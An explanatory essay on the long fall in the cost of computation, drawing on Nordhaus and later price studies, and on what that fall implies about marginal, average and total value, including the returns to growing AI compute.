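# How the economic value of a computation fell as computing grew, and what that suggests about AI compute

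## What the value of a computation means

Computing power is an input to production, like steel or electricity, and its price has fallen further than that of any other good on record. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 computing devices. By his medians, the price of a unit of computing power fell by a factor of more than a hundred billion between the 1940s and 2000–2006. Buyers responded by putting computers to uses that nobody would have paid for at the old prices. Whether the value of a computation also fell depends on the definition of value.

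The early uses of computers were few and urgent. The US Army spent $486,804 on ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, because it needed firing tables, which gunners used to aim. A skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to compute the path of a shell that flies for 60 seconds, while ENIAC took 30 seconds (Weik, 1961, *The ENIAC Story*). World War II ended before the machine was ready, and its first job was a calculation for Edward Teller's design of a thermonuclear bomb (Seidel, 1996, *From Mars to Minerva*). Weik recalls no commercial use of electronic computers until about 1951.

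By 2007 most of the world's computing power was in homes and offices. Personal computers held 66% of general-purpose capacity, game consoles 25% and mobile phones 6%, on estimates from Hilbert and López (2012) that Naik (2014) compiled. The consoles together had more computing power than all the world's supercomputers, according to Popular Science's *All the Digital Data In the World*. In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) describes the computing power outside data centers as idle or running trivial workloads most of the time, though this is his impression, not a measurement.

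This history bears on whether doubling the world's stock of AI computing power would double its output. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher on the economics of advanced AI, compares computing power with people. When a country's population doubles and it has time to build the matching capital, its output roughly doubles or better. By Shulman's rough estimate, when the amount of computing power doubled, the computer industry's revenue historically grew by "maybe one-fifth of a doubling". Shulman expects that fraction to rise to one or more if AI can replace human workers. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists diminishing economic returns to additional compute among the factors that could slow progress.

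### Operations and their price

An operation is one elementary step of a computer, such as an addition. ENIAC could do 5,000 additions a second. The usual unit for scientific and AI work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a step of arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point. Operations are not exactly alike across machines, so Nordhaus measures how often a machine can complete a standard bundle of tasks rather than counting steps. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) likewise treats central processors, graphics chips and rented cloud servers as different ways of delivering one output, computation. Computation used as an economic input is commonly called "compute".

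The compute stock is all the hardware installed at a given time, measured by how much computation it could do at full use. For example, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's AI compute stock tripled in 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

People usually buy machines rather than operations, so the price of an operation has to be calculated. Nordhaus does this with a user cost, the yearly cost of owning and running a machine. His formula includes 10% a year for interest and 10% for loss of value, and assumes 2,000 hours of use a year. ENIAC's purchase price then comes to about $97,000 a year, spread over 36 billion additions, or roughly $2.70 per million additions in the dollars of the time. Power, staff and replacement vacuum tubes would add to that.

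### Marginal, average and total value

The marginal value of compute is what one more operation is worth to the user who values it most among those not yet served. Neil Thompson, who studies computing and innovation at MIT, says in MIT's *Q&A* that going from no computer to one is a huge change, while going from 100 to 101 adds far less. The average value is the total benefit from all operations divided by their number, so it includes the large benefit of the first computer as well as the smaller benefit of the 101st.

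A small market with invented numbers shows how much the two can differ. A weapons laboratory would pay up to $100 per million operations and wants 1 million a year. Payroll offices would pay up to $10 and want 20 million. People who write on a computer would pay up to $1 and want 300 million, and people who play games would pay up to 10 cents and want 2,000 million. In each row below, the price is just low enough to bring in the next group.

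| Price per million operations | Newest use | Millions of operations bought | Total spending | Total benefit | Consumer surplus | Average benefit per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Weapons design | 1 | $100 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| $10 | Payroll | 21 | $210 | $300 | $90 | $14.29 |
| $1 | Writing | 321 | $321 | $600 | $279 | $1.87 |
| $0.10 | Games | 2,321 | $232 | $800 | $568 | $0.34 |

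From the top row to the bottom, the value of a million operations to the newest buyers falls a thousandfold, while total benefit rises eightfold. In a market with many users, the last buyer served and the first one left out value an operation almost equally, so the price is practically the same as the marginal value. The laboratory's own calculations are still worth $100 a year to it, but it now pays 10 cents for them.

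Total spending, which is also the sellers' revenue, is the price times the number of operations bought. Consumer surplus is the benefit users receive beyond what they pay. When the price drops to $10, the laboratory gets $100 worth of computing for $10, a surplus of $90. Spending can fall while the benefit to users rises. The last price cut in the table reduces sellers' revenue by $89, but it gives users $200 more benefit and brings computing to the most people. The fall in revenue therefore doesn't mean that computing became less important.

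Whether spending rises or falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, written ε, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, give the standard definition:

ε = −(P/Q) · (dQ/dP)

where P is the price and Q the quantity. The minus sign makes ε a positive number, since quantity rises as price falls. Demand is elastic when ε is above 1 and inelastic when it is below. In one of their worked examples the price falls by a sixth, buyers take half as much again, and spending therefore rises by a quarter. The invented market above is elastic for the first two price cuts and inelastic for the last.

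### What a constant elasticity implies

Real demand curves bend, and elasticity changes along them. Economists often assume a constant elasticity anyway, because the algebra is simple and the result is easy to compare with data. Demand then has the form

Q = A · P^(−ε)

where A stands for the size of the market. Turning the formula round gives the price at which buyers will take a given quantity. Buyers go on buying until one more operation is worth only its price, so this is also the marginal value:

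P = (Q/A)^(−1/ε), which is proportional to Q^(−1/ε).

Multiplying by Q gives total spending:

P · Q is proportional to Q^β, with β = 1 − 1/ε.

The exponent β is the number to watch. As Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note, the elasticity of a power function is simply its exponent, so β is the percentage by which spending grows when compute grows by one percent. Here is what happens when the quantity of compute rises a hundredfold:

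| Elasticity ε | Exponent β | Marginal value per operation | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Falls 100 times | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 1/6 | Falls about 46 times | Rises about 2.2 times |
| 2 | 1/2 | Falls 10 times | Rises 10 times |

In the middle case, the marginal value falls by a factor of 100^(1/1.2), or about 46, so a hundred times as many operations at a forty-sixth of the price cost about 2.2 times as much in total. A modest change in ε makes a large difference to this result. For spending to double whenever compute doubles, β must equal 1, which requires an infinite ε, meaning that an extra operation is worth as much as the ones before it. The question about AI is then whether β for AI compute is anywhere near 1. Shulman's one-fifth corresponds to a β of about 0.2. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes in its model of an AI takeoff that the value of AI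 services to customers grows with the square root of compute, which makes β one half.

Measured elasticities for computing are scarce and inconsistent. Hull and Sattath cite an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, and newer studies of cloud computing that mostly find values either between 0.63 and 0.94 or about 0.5. When the elasticity is below 1, the exponent is negative and spending falls as compute grows. At 0.5, a hundredfold rise in compute would cut spending to a hundredth of what it was. As Hull and Sattath point out, all of these figures are for rented virtual machines, and customers probably had little time after a price change to find new uses for computers. The response over decades could be much larger. For AI, modelers have so far mostly assumed a value. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) assumes that demand for running AI models will be elastic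 because lower prices open up new applications, while *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes elasticities of 0.2 to 0.7 on the ground that computing is a small part of what an AI service is worth. As AI compute gets cheaper, spending on it would grow under the first assumption and shrink under the second.

The formulas also hold A fixed, but A changed over eighty years. Incomes rose, programmers wrote software, and networks connected the machines, so people wanted more computing at any given price. A historical ratio such as Shulman's combines these shifts in demand with movement along a single demand curve, so it does not isolate β.

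Total benefit behaves differently from spending here too. It is the area under the demand curve, the sum of what each operation was worth to its buyer. With ε equal to 1, a hundredfold rise in compute leaves spending unchanged but adds benefit worth about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) times one year's spending, all of which goes to users as consumer surplus. With ε above 1, total benefit equals spending divided by β, which is twice spending when ε is 2 and six times spending when ε is 1.2. The multiple is larger when demand is less elastic because the steeper curve implies enormous values for the first operations, at quantities so small that nobody has observed a price for them.

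### What "value per operation" can refer to

A claim that value per operation fell may refer to the marginal value, spending per operation, or the average benefit. Nordhaus means the marginal value when he writes that the fall in the cost of computation "was probably matched by a similar decline in the marginal productivity of computing". His inference assumes that buyers can get as many operations as they want at the going price, and that they stop when one more is not worth the price.

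Spending per operation is total spending divided by the number of operations. It equals the marginal value if everyone pays one price and uses everything they buy, but the two differ when people own machines they don't fully use. John Cook (2019) describes a case from about 2002 at MD Anderson Cancer Center, where his group needed hundreds of hours of processor time in bursts to simulate clinical trials. The group installed software to borrow idle office PCs, which left it with spare computing power between simulations. It looked for something worthwhile but not urgent to run and found nothing. Somebody had paid for those PCs, so spending per operation was well above zero, yet one more operation was worth a good deal during a simulation and almost nothing between simulations. Cook's explanation is that computer time loses its value as soon as it stops being the bottleneck.

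Both of these quantities can be calculated from prices and a record of how many operations people bought and used, but the average benefit cannot. Prices give a lower bound on it, since people do not knowingly pay more for computing than they expect to get from it, but no upper bound. Suppose the weapons laboratory in the invented market had valued its million operations at $10,000 instead of $100. It would have bought the same amount at every price in the table, but the total benefit in the last row would be $10,700 instead of $800, and the average benefit per million operations would be $4.61 instead of 34 cents. To tell the two markets apart, one would need to know what the computing was for and what it was worth to the people who used it. Nordhaus found "virtually no information" on the mix of applications over time, their relative importance or their prices.

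## How far the cost of an operation fell

Nordhaus measured what computing cost because there was almost no record of what each application was worth. His series runs from clerks with pencils in 1850 to desktop PCs in 2006. Over that time, the real cost of a standard computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, nearly all of it after 1944. Later studies extend the record to 2022 for ordinary processors and to 2025 for AI chips, and show that costs kept falling. Economists disagree about how much the decline slowed after the mid-2000s.

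### How Nordhaus built his series

Nordhaus compared a clerk, an adding machine and a Pentium on one scale of computing power, with manual arithmetic set equal to one. A person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power. A machine with a power of 1,000 does in one second what that person does in 1,000 seconds.

The yardstick changes along the way because the tasks did. Until World War II nearly all commercial machines could only add, so Nordhaus compares addition times. For computers from the war to about 1975 he uses a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation fitted to the performance of real machines:

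power = 10⁶ × (word length − 7) × memory / (calculation time + input-output time)

A machine scores higher if it has more memory and a longer word length, which is the number of binary digits it handles at once. Slow arithmetic or slow reading and printing lower the score. For later machines, Nordhaus relies on benchmarks, standard sets of programs that testers time on each computer. The best known come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC. The 2000 edition of its benchmarks included chess, word processing, file compression and quantum physics.

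Nordhaus then links the measures into a chain. Coyle and Hampton did the same with newer SPEC tests. One Cisco server scored 83 on the 2006 test and 9.86 on the 2017 test, so they multiplied every 2017 score by 83/9.86, or about 8.4, to put it on the 2006 scale. Small errors could build up over many such links. As a check, the economist Ray Fair timed a Dell PC for Nordhaus on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The Dell was about 470 billion times as powerful as a person on this direct test and 410 billion times on the chained index.

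Nordhaus applies the user cost described in the previous section and adds estimates of operating costs. He assumes that a machine loses 10% of its value a year, which is probably too little for a modern PC. If the true loss were 40%, interest and loss of value together would come to half the machine's price each year instead of a fifth, and every operation would cost two and a half times as much. Although that is a large error for one machine, it barely affects a series in which the cost falls by a factor of trillions.

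The early data are weaker. Nordhaus and his assistant found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considers both the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three.

### The results

The table gives the cost of a million units of computation, which would take one person about 278 hours. Each figure is the median for the devices of its period.

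| Period | Cost of a million units (2006 dollars) | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | $458 | |
| Late 19th century | $146 | 3 times |
| 1900–1939 | $92 | 1.6 times |
| 1940–1949 | $26 | 3.6 times |
| 1950–1959 | $0.76 | 34 times |
| 1960–1969 | $0.034 | 23 times |
| 1970–1979 | $0.00059 | 57 times |
| 1980–1989 | $0.000047 | 13 times |
| 1990–1999 | $0.00000002 | 2,300 times |
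| 2000–2006 | $0.00000000014 | 150 times |

The figure for the 1950s is a correction. Nordhaus's paper gives $76.40, which would mean that the cost tripled while machines became 70 times faster. His growth rates for the periods before and after both imply about 76 cents, so the printed number almost certainly has the wrong exponent.

At the manual rate, a dollar bought about 36 minutes of a clerk's arithmetic. At the 2000–2006 median, it bought as much arithmetic as one clerk would do in 230 million years, working nonstop. Wages rose over the same period, so the cost of an operation fell ten times more relative to the price of labor, by a factor of about 73 trillion.

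Nordhaus gives his rates of decline in logarithmic form, which makes them larger than the equivalent percentage falls. At a logarithmic rate r, the price after one year is e^(−r) times the starting price. His rate for 1945–1980 is 37% a year, so the price fell by 31% a year and halved in a little under two years. After 1980 the rate was 64%, so the price fell by 47% a year and halved about every 13 months.

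Before World War II, computing improved by around 3% a year, close to the pace of the overall economy. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Even in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five contests. A statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, although the data aren't precise enough to rule out the years just before or after.

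Costs had been falling fast for two decades, first with vacuum tubes and then with separate transistors, when Gordon Moore described Moore's law in 1965. People often credit the fall to this law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The fall was slowest in 1975–1985, at a logarithmic 22% a year, and fastest in 1985–1995, at 74%. Nordhaus could not work out what caused the slower progress of the 1960s and 1970s. Even the slow decade was quick by the standards of other technologies. In the half-century after its introduction, electricity became cheaper relative to wages by 6% a year, compared with 47% a year for computing power in the six decades after the war.

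The price of an operation at any one time varied between machines. IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer had a list price of $50 million in 2002, which was about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell PC in 2004. Customers paid the higher price because their problems were too large for a PC.

### Why official indexes fell more slowly

Government statisticians also track computer prices, but find much smaller declines. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that the real price of personal computers fell at a logarithmic rate of 28.6% a year from 1990 to 2004, compared with 57.5% a year from 1990 to 2002 for Nordhaus's price of computing power. Over ten years, a computer becomes 17 times cheaper at the first rate, and computation becomes more than 300 times cheaper at the second.

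The official figure is a quality-adjusted price index, which tries to separate changes in price from changes in the product. Many such indexes for computers are hedonic. To build one, statisticians collect the prices and features of many models, use a regression to estimate how much each feature adds to the price, and treat any price change the features do not explain as the true change.

Nordhaus gives two reasons for the gap. One is that the official indexes are based on a computer's specifications rather than its performance. A regression that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics used until 2003 included clock speed, memory, hard drive size, and whether the machine had a DVD drive or speakers, but no measure of how fast it ran programs. If a new chip design does more work at the same clock speed, such an index misses the gain.

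The other reason, which Nordhaus thinks more important, is that computers do much more than compute. In late 2005 an Intel Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell desktop that contained it cost $809. The remaining $591 paid for drives, ports, software, assembly and the box. Suppose processing gets cheaper by 57% a year and everything else by 20%. An index that weights the two by their share of the price would fall by about 30% a year, close to the official figure. The 20% is invented, but the example shows how the price of computers can fall much more slowly than the cost of operations.

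Nordhaus's series has the opposite problem, since it attributes the whole price of the machine, including its extras, to computation. He estimates that leaving out the extras would raise the rate of decline between 1965 and 2005 from 45% to 48% a year. The official approach is the right one in principle for measuring what a household gets for the price of a PC, but measuring the cost of an operation requires something like Nordhaus's approach.

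### The dispute over a slowdown

Clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs per second, rose for decades until around 2004, when chips had become too hot to run any faster. Manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip instead. Over the next few years, the official US price index for microprocessors almost stopped falling.

*How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2015) argues that the index had become inaccurate. It was a matched-model index, which follows the price of the same chip from one period to the next. Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300 and then releases one that is 50% faster at the same price. If Intel cuts the old chip to $200, so that both cost the same per unit of speed, the index falls by a third. If Intel leaves the old chip at $300, the index doesn't move, although buyers now get 50% more speed for their money.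 Between 2003 and 2006, Intel switched from cutting the prices of old chips to leaving them unchanged. Every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, compared with about 10% of those introduced in 2012.

Byrne and his coauthors therefore compared different chips, using SPEC scores to adjust for speed. For each pair of neighboring years they estimated

ln(price) = α + β · ln(SPEC score) + δ · D

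where D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second, so δ is the change in the price of a chip of given speed. They prefer to use only each chip's price at launch, because Intel may have offered unpublished discounts on older chips, or may have sold few of them at the old price. The table compares their results with the official index, in ordinary percentages per year.

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2008 | 2008–2013 |
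|---|---|---|---|
| Official matched-model index | −48% | −29% | −8% |
| Launch prices, adjusted for SPEC scores | −52% | −37% | −43% |
| Launch prices, adjusted for technical features | −43% | −1% | −21% |

The last row replaces the SPEC score with features such as clock speed, number of cores and memory, which changes the result a lot. Byrne and colleagues trust the SPEC version because the version based on features implies that chips barely improved for a decade after 2003, even though benchmark scores kept rising.

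Flamm (2018) argues in *Measuring Moore's Law* that the slowdown was real. The benchmark scores of Intel's desktop processors rose by about 60% a year in 1995–2000, by a third a year in 2000–2004, and by only 17% to 25% a year in 2005–2016. His hedonic price index, which adjusts for technical features, fell by 50% a year from 2001 to 2004 and by 3% a year from 2010 to 2014. Other parts of the industry slowed too. South Korea's export price for DRAM, the standard computer memory, fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose slightly over the next five years. Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD complained publicly that the manufacturing cost of a transistor was no longer falling as it used to.

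Flamm also tested for hidden discounts, using 1,580 monthly retail prices for 163 Intel processors between 2000 and 2010. If Intel had begun discounting its older chips after 2006, their retail prices should have started to fall further below the published list prices. He found no such change, though he acknowledges that this does not prove what Intel charged the large computer makers.

The retail test weakens one argument for using launch prices, but it doesn't weaken the criticism of the official index. Even if everyone paid the list price, buyers could switch to a faster chip for the same money, and a matched-model index would not capture that improvement.

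However, the 43% in the table overstates how fast operations got cheaper. In the regressions for 2008–2013, β averages about 2.9, so a chip that was 10% faster cost about 32% more. A large fall in the price of a given speed therefore bought only a modest amount of additional speed. Someone who spent the same sum each year would have got 0.57^(−1/2.9) times as much speed as the year before, a gain of about 21%, and the price per unit of speed would have fallen by about 17% a year. This is close to what Flamm's benchmark figures imply. The two sides also agree that performance growth slowed. Byrne and his coauthors put it at 60% a year in the 1990s and 32% a year from 2000 to 2013. The cost of an operation did fall more slowly than before, but the official index exaggerated the slowdown.

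### From 2000 to the present

Coyle and Hampton carried Nordhaus's approach forward to 2022, matching SPEC scores to the prices of individual processors. They also added graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and that most AI systems run on, with price data from Epoch AI. Their paper reports rates in base-10 logarithms, which look much smaller than Nordhaus's natural ones. Converted to ordinary percentages, the average yearly falls in the cost of computation were:

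| Period | Ordinary processors | GPUs | Official semiconductor index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36% | | 6% |
| 2005–2015 | 19% | 28% (from 2006) | 5% |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 17% | 3% |

The 3% for recent processors is an average of four tests with different results. The cost still fell by 9% to 11% a year on the two tests that measure how many tasks a chip completes in a given time, which fully count the work of multiple cores. It rose by about 15% a year on the test of how fast a chip finishes a single task of scientific arithmetic. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users pushed those prices up, and that chip shortages during the pandemic may have added to the increase.

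How fast the overall cost of computing fell depends on how much of it had moved to GPUs, and nobody has good data on that. Coyle and Hampton estimated the fall for 2015–2022 under three assumptions. The cost fell by about 4% a year if GPUs made up 5% of use by the end of the period, 17% if they made up half, and 13% with weights taken from the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The price of rented computing followed a similar path. After adjusting for inflation, the price of two popular Amazon cloud services in the UK fell fastest around late 2013, when a competitor entered the market, and more slowly after the middle of the decade.

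Coyle and Hampton asked whether slower progress in computing could explain why productivity growth fell in many rich countries in the mid-2000s. They conclude that it could not. They date the slowdown in computing mainly to 2015, a decade after productivity growth fell, and write that computational power is "not the binding constraint on growth". In their view, the obstacle is that firms have to reorganize and invest in skills before they can use computers well.

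Their own table fits the timing argument rather badly. Processor costs fell roughly half as fast each year after 2005, and the change is statistically significant in three of the four tests. Including GPUs hardly alters the average for 2005–2015. Still, computing became about eight times cheaper over that decade while productivity stagnated, which is hard to explain if a shortage of cheap computing held firms back.

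The cost of an operation has fallen faster for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of all the AI chips customers bought in each quarter grew by about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), and Epoch AI still gave that rate in November 2026. At that rate, the price of an operation falls by a third each year. On Nordhaus's logarithmic scale the decline is 40% a year, which is slightly faster than in 1945–1980 and much slower than after 1980.

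Chips have become more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much, after inflation, as its P100 did in 2016, but the increase in speed was larger than the increase in price. Three years is also a short period, and the estimate depends on the method. Epoch AI earlier estimated that leading AI chips became about 30% more cost-effective each year. These series generally use a chip's theoretical top speed and its purchase price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, notes that electricity, cooling and infrastructure are extra.

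### What the series leave out

Processing speed improved more than the rest of the computer did. Between the 1940s and 2000–2006, the median machine in Nordhaus's data became about 500 million times more powerful, while its fast memory grew only about 4.4 million times. Programs that hold a lot of data in memory therefore gained less than the fall in the price of operations suggests. Nordhaus also leaves out networks, reliability, size and portability. For example, counting operations doesn't capture a 2006 PC's ability to send email and open web pages.

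The price of an operation leaves out both the cost of software and the gains from better algorithms. In the studies that Flamm cites, the quality-adjusted price of packaged software fell by only 6% to 20% a year, so a complete computing job got cheaper more slowly than the operations in it. However, a better algorithm can produce the same result with fewer operations, which lowers the cost of the job without changing the price per operation. This effect is large in AI. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with a language model has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. It attributes a factor of about three to better algorithms, twice the yearly gain that Epoch AI finds in the chips.

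The changing mix of tasks is the hardest omission to correct. An ideal index would weight each task by its economic importance, but the benchmarks mostly weight every program equally, so simulating quarks may count as much as word processing. The choice of programs affects the result even over short periods. When Nordhaus compared two PC benchmarks on the same 30 machines over 11 months, performance per dollar improved at 24% a year on one and 38% on the other, and the publishers could not explain the difference. He thinks his long-run series, if anything, understates the fall. The cost of addition alone fell at nearly the same rate as his full index, but most of what a PC did in 2006 was impossible in 1900 at any price.

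## What a falling price says about value

A business that can buy as much computing as it likes will keep adding machines until the last one earns just enough to cover its yearly user cost. Stopping earlier would forgo profit, and continuing would lose money. The marginal value of an operation is what the last machine earns divided by the number of operations it performs. When the user cost of an operation falls a thousandfold, buyers expand until the marginal value has fallen by about as much.

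Nordhaus concludes that the growth in computer power "does not imply that there were correspondingly large increases in economic welfare". One of his rough estimates shows why. Around 1950, the United States had computing power equal to about one clerk doing arithmetic for each hour that people worked. By 2005, it had the equivalent of about a trillion clerks. At the manual price in his series, around $1.65 per clerk-hour, a trillion clerks would have cost $1.65 trillion an hour, which nobody would have paid for the computing available to a worker in 2005.

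Nordhaus puts more weight on the size of the computer stock. As a first approximation, better machines add to welfare in proportion to how fast they improve and to their share of all capital. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so the same yearly improvement was worth about 23 times as much to the economy in 2000. This rule assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which an input's share of total income stays the same however cheap it becomes. Computers' share of capital rose so much that the assumption may be adequate for a single year but not for the whole period.

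### Do buyers stop at the right point?

Economists have tested whether firms buy the right amount of computing by estimating how much computers add to output. The first step is to work out how much they ought to add. Lichtenberg (1993), in *The Output Contributions of Computer Equipment and Personnel*, uses the standard formula:

user cost = P × (r + d + f)

where P is the purchase price, r the interest rate, d the yearly rate of depreciation and f the yearly fall in the price of new machines. For computers in 1960–1990 he takes 7%, 20% and 15%, which makes 42% of the purchase price. For other capital he takes 7% interest and 5% depreciation, and subtracts 5% because its price was rising, which leaves 7%. A thousand dollars' worth of computers therefore has to bring in $420 a year to pay for itself, while other equipment of the same value needs to bring in only $70.

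Lichtenberg applied this to estimates that Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had made for several hundred large American companies. A 1% increase in computer capital was associated with 0.0061% more output, compared with 0.0462% for other capital, a ratio of about 13%. The computers were worth 1.4% as much as the other capital, but they cost six times as much per dollar to hold, so their yearly cost was about 8.5% as large. Computers therefore produced about one and a half times as much per dollar of yearly cost as other capital, though Lichtenberg warns that the difference may not be statistically significant. His own estimates for 1988–1991 show substantial excess returns.

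Other studies had different results. *Information Technology as a Factor of Production* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1995) cites one that found no measurable return to computers in 1978–1984, and another in which the last dollar spent on them returned only 80 cents. It also finds that up to half of the benefit in the more favorable studies may reflect differences between firms, since a well-managed firm may both produce more and buy more computers. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) finds that computers at 527 large US firms earned normal returns over one year but contributed up to five times as much over five to seven years. Firms also had to invest in other things to get those gains, so computers alone don't account for them.

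A fivefold error would matter a great deal to a manager, but it hardly affects the long-run inference. The cost of computation fell by a factor of about 37 million between the 1950s and the 1990s, by Nordhaus's medians. If marginal value had equaled user cost at the start and been five times user cost at the end, it would still have fallen by a factor of more than seven million.

### Lumps, market power and idle machines

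Buyers also can't choose any quantity of computing they like, because they have to buy whole computers, and two slow machines may not be able to replace a fast one. *Why Do Computers Depreciate?* (Geske, Ramey and Shapiro, 2004) gives the example of a program that needs a 400 MHz processor and will not run well on two 200 MHz machines. A whole PC is worth at least its price to its buyer, but the last operation may be worth much less than the average one.

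The choice between models gives a better measure. *From Superminis to Supercomputers* (Greenstein, 1996) models the mainframe market, and in its model a buyer who is undecided between two sizes values the extra capacity at exactly the difference in price. If one PC costs $800 and another that is 50% faster costs $900, a buyer undecided between them values the extra speed at $100, whereas the same amount of speed in the cheaper machine costs $400. Extra speed can also cost more than the average. In the regressions for Intel's chips described in the previous section, it cost roughly three times the average price in 2008–2013. The price per operation can therefore be a few times higher or lower than the marginal value.

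Buyers compare a machine's value with its price, whatever it cost to make. So when a seller has market power and charges a large markup, the price still measures marginal value, but the cost of production does not. Greenstein estimates that mainframe prices fell between 1968 and 1981 partly because costs fell and partly because market power changed. In one version of his estimates, the index of production costs fell from 100 to 6 over those years, but in a version that lets market power vary over time, it fell only to 19.

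The most serious difficulty is that user cost applies to the whole machine, but people decide whether to run one more program after the machine has been paid for, when an extra operation costs little more than the electricity. Suppose a PC has a user cost of $500 a year and is switched on for 2,000 hours, but its owner needs the last bit of its capacity during only 100 of them. That last bit has to be worth its whole annual cost in those 100 hours, at a rate equivalent to $5 an hour for the full machine, and may be worth nothing in the other 1,900. Dividing $500 by 2,000 hours gives 25 cents an hour, which averages the busy and quiet hours. The argument from cost to marginal value therefore holds for capacity over a year, but barely applies to an extra operation at a quiet moment.

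### Why old computers lose their value

User cost also depends on how quickly a computer loses value. In the 1990s, a PC sold for about a third of its original price after two years, although it could still do the same computations. Geske and colleagues studied 3,112 resale prices of Compaq and Gateway computers between 1990 and 2001 to find out why they lost value. On average, a machine had lost 77% of its price by the time it was resold.

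The largest part of the loss came from cheaper replacements. While the first owner had the machine, the price of a new computer with the same features fell by 66% on average, or about 32% a year. The used machine was also worth 41% less than such a replacement. Of this further loss, buyers lost about 21% of the value as soon as they bought the machine, which Geske and colleagues attribute to the costs of installing and reselling it and to the value of choosing one's own configuration. Obsolescence took 28% and age only 7%. (These losses compound, and each is an average over different machines, so they don't add up to the total.)

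Geske and colleagues measured obsolescence mainly by how many generations a computer's processor was behind the latest one. A lag of one generation made almost no difference to the resale price. By their estimates, a lag of two cut it by about 37% and a lag of three by about 70%. Without these measures of obsolescence, a PC would appear to lose at least 13% of its value a year from age alone.

Cheaper hardware helped make older computers obsolete. As memory and processors got cheaper, programmers wrote software that needed more of both, and older machines ran it badly or not at all. New microwave ovens got cheaper too, but this did not make old ones obsolete, because the electricity supply they depend on did not change. So the value of an operation on a PC depended partly on what other people's computers could do.

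A falling price therefore affects user cost in two ways. It makes the machine cheaper to buy, but the owner also loses more by holding it. *How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?* (Doms, Dunn and colleagues, 2004) finds that PCs lose roughly half their remaining value each year. With 10% added for interest, the user cost would be about 60% of the price, rather than Nordhaus's 20%. If that ratio never changed, user cost and price would still fall at the same rate.

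The ratio did change, however. The table uses preliminary estimates for desktop PCs from *Time Variation in Rates of Depreciation and Price Change for Personal Computers* (Byrne, Dunn and Pinto, 2016). The last column adds Lichtenberg's 7% for interest to the other two, and simple addition is only a rough method when the rates are so high.

| Period | Yearly fall in the price of an equivalent PC | Yearly depreciation | User cost as a share of purchase price |
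|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1994 | 34% | 8% | 48% |
| 1995–2004 | 38% | 16% | 60% |
| 2005–2014 | 12% | 14% | 33% |

A PC that cost $1,000 had to provide about $600 worth of computing a year in 1995–2004, but about $330 worth in the following decade. So when price declines slowed, the marginal value of computing fell further than its purchase price, and the ratio of the two dropped by almost half. The split between depreciation and price decline is uncertain. When Byrne, Dunn and Pinto adjusted for processors' benchmark scores, estimated depreciation fell from 19% to 10% a year and the estimated price decline rose from 19% to 27%, but their sum, which determines user cost, hardly changed.

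### What the earlier uses are still worth

The earlier uses of computing keep their value, so the average benefit of an operation falls by less than the price, but it must still have fallen enormously. Suppose the computing available for each hour of work in 2005 was worth $100, which is more than an average hour of work produced. That computing could do the arithmetic of a trillion clerks, so each clerk-hour of arithmetic was worth about 16 billion times less than its manual price of $1.65. Over the same period, the price of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. The average benefit could therefore have fallen by a factor several hundred times smaller, but it could also have fallen much further if the computing was worth much less than $100.

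Economists have tried to estimate the consumer surplus from computers by using the demand curve to add up what buyers gained as the price fell. *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* (Brynjolfsson, 1996) did this in four ways with US government data. All four showed that spending on information technology generated about $50 billion to $70 billion in net value in 1987 and added about 0.3% a year to economic growth. Brynjolfsson concludes that the investments were worth about three times as much to consumers as they cost. The method assumes that buyers' willingness to pay reflects what computing is worth to them, so it cannot show whether they bought too much or too little. An earlier study of banks, finance and insurance, *Measuring the Spillovers from Technical Advance* (Bresnahan, 1986), also used the demand for computers, because there was no good measure of what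 those industries produced. It found a very large gain that computer manufacturers did not capture.

In *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers*, Greenwood and Kopecky estimate that the introduction of PCs was worth 2% to 3% of consumer spending. They use a model in which nobody buys a computer above a certain price, to avoid giving the first computers an unlimited value. The estimated benefit is substantial for one product but tiny compared with the fall in the price of an operation.

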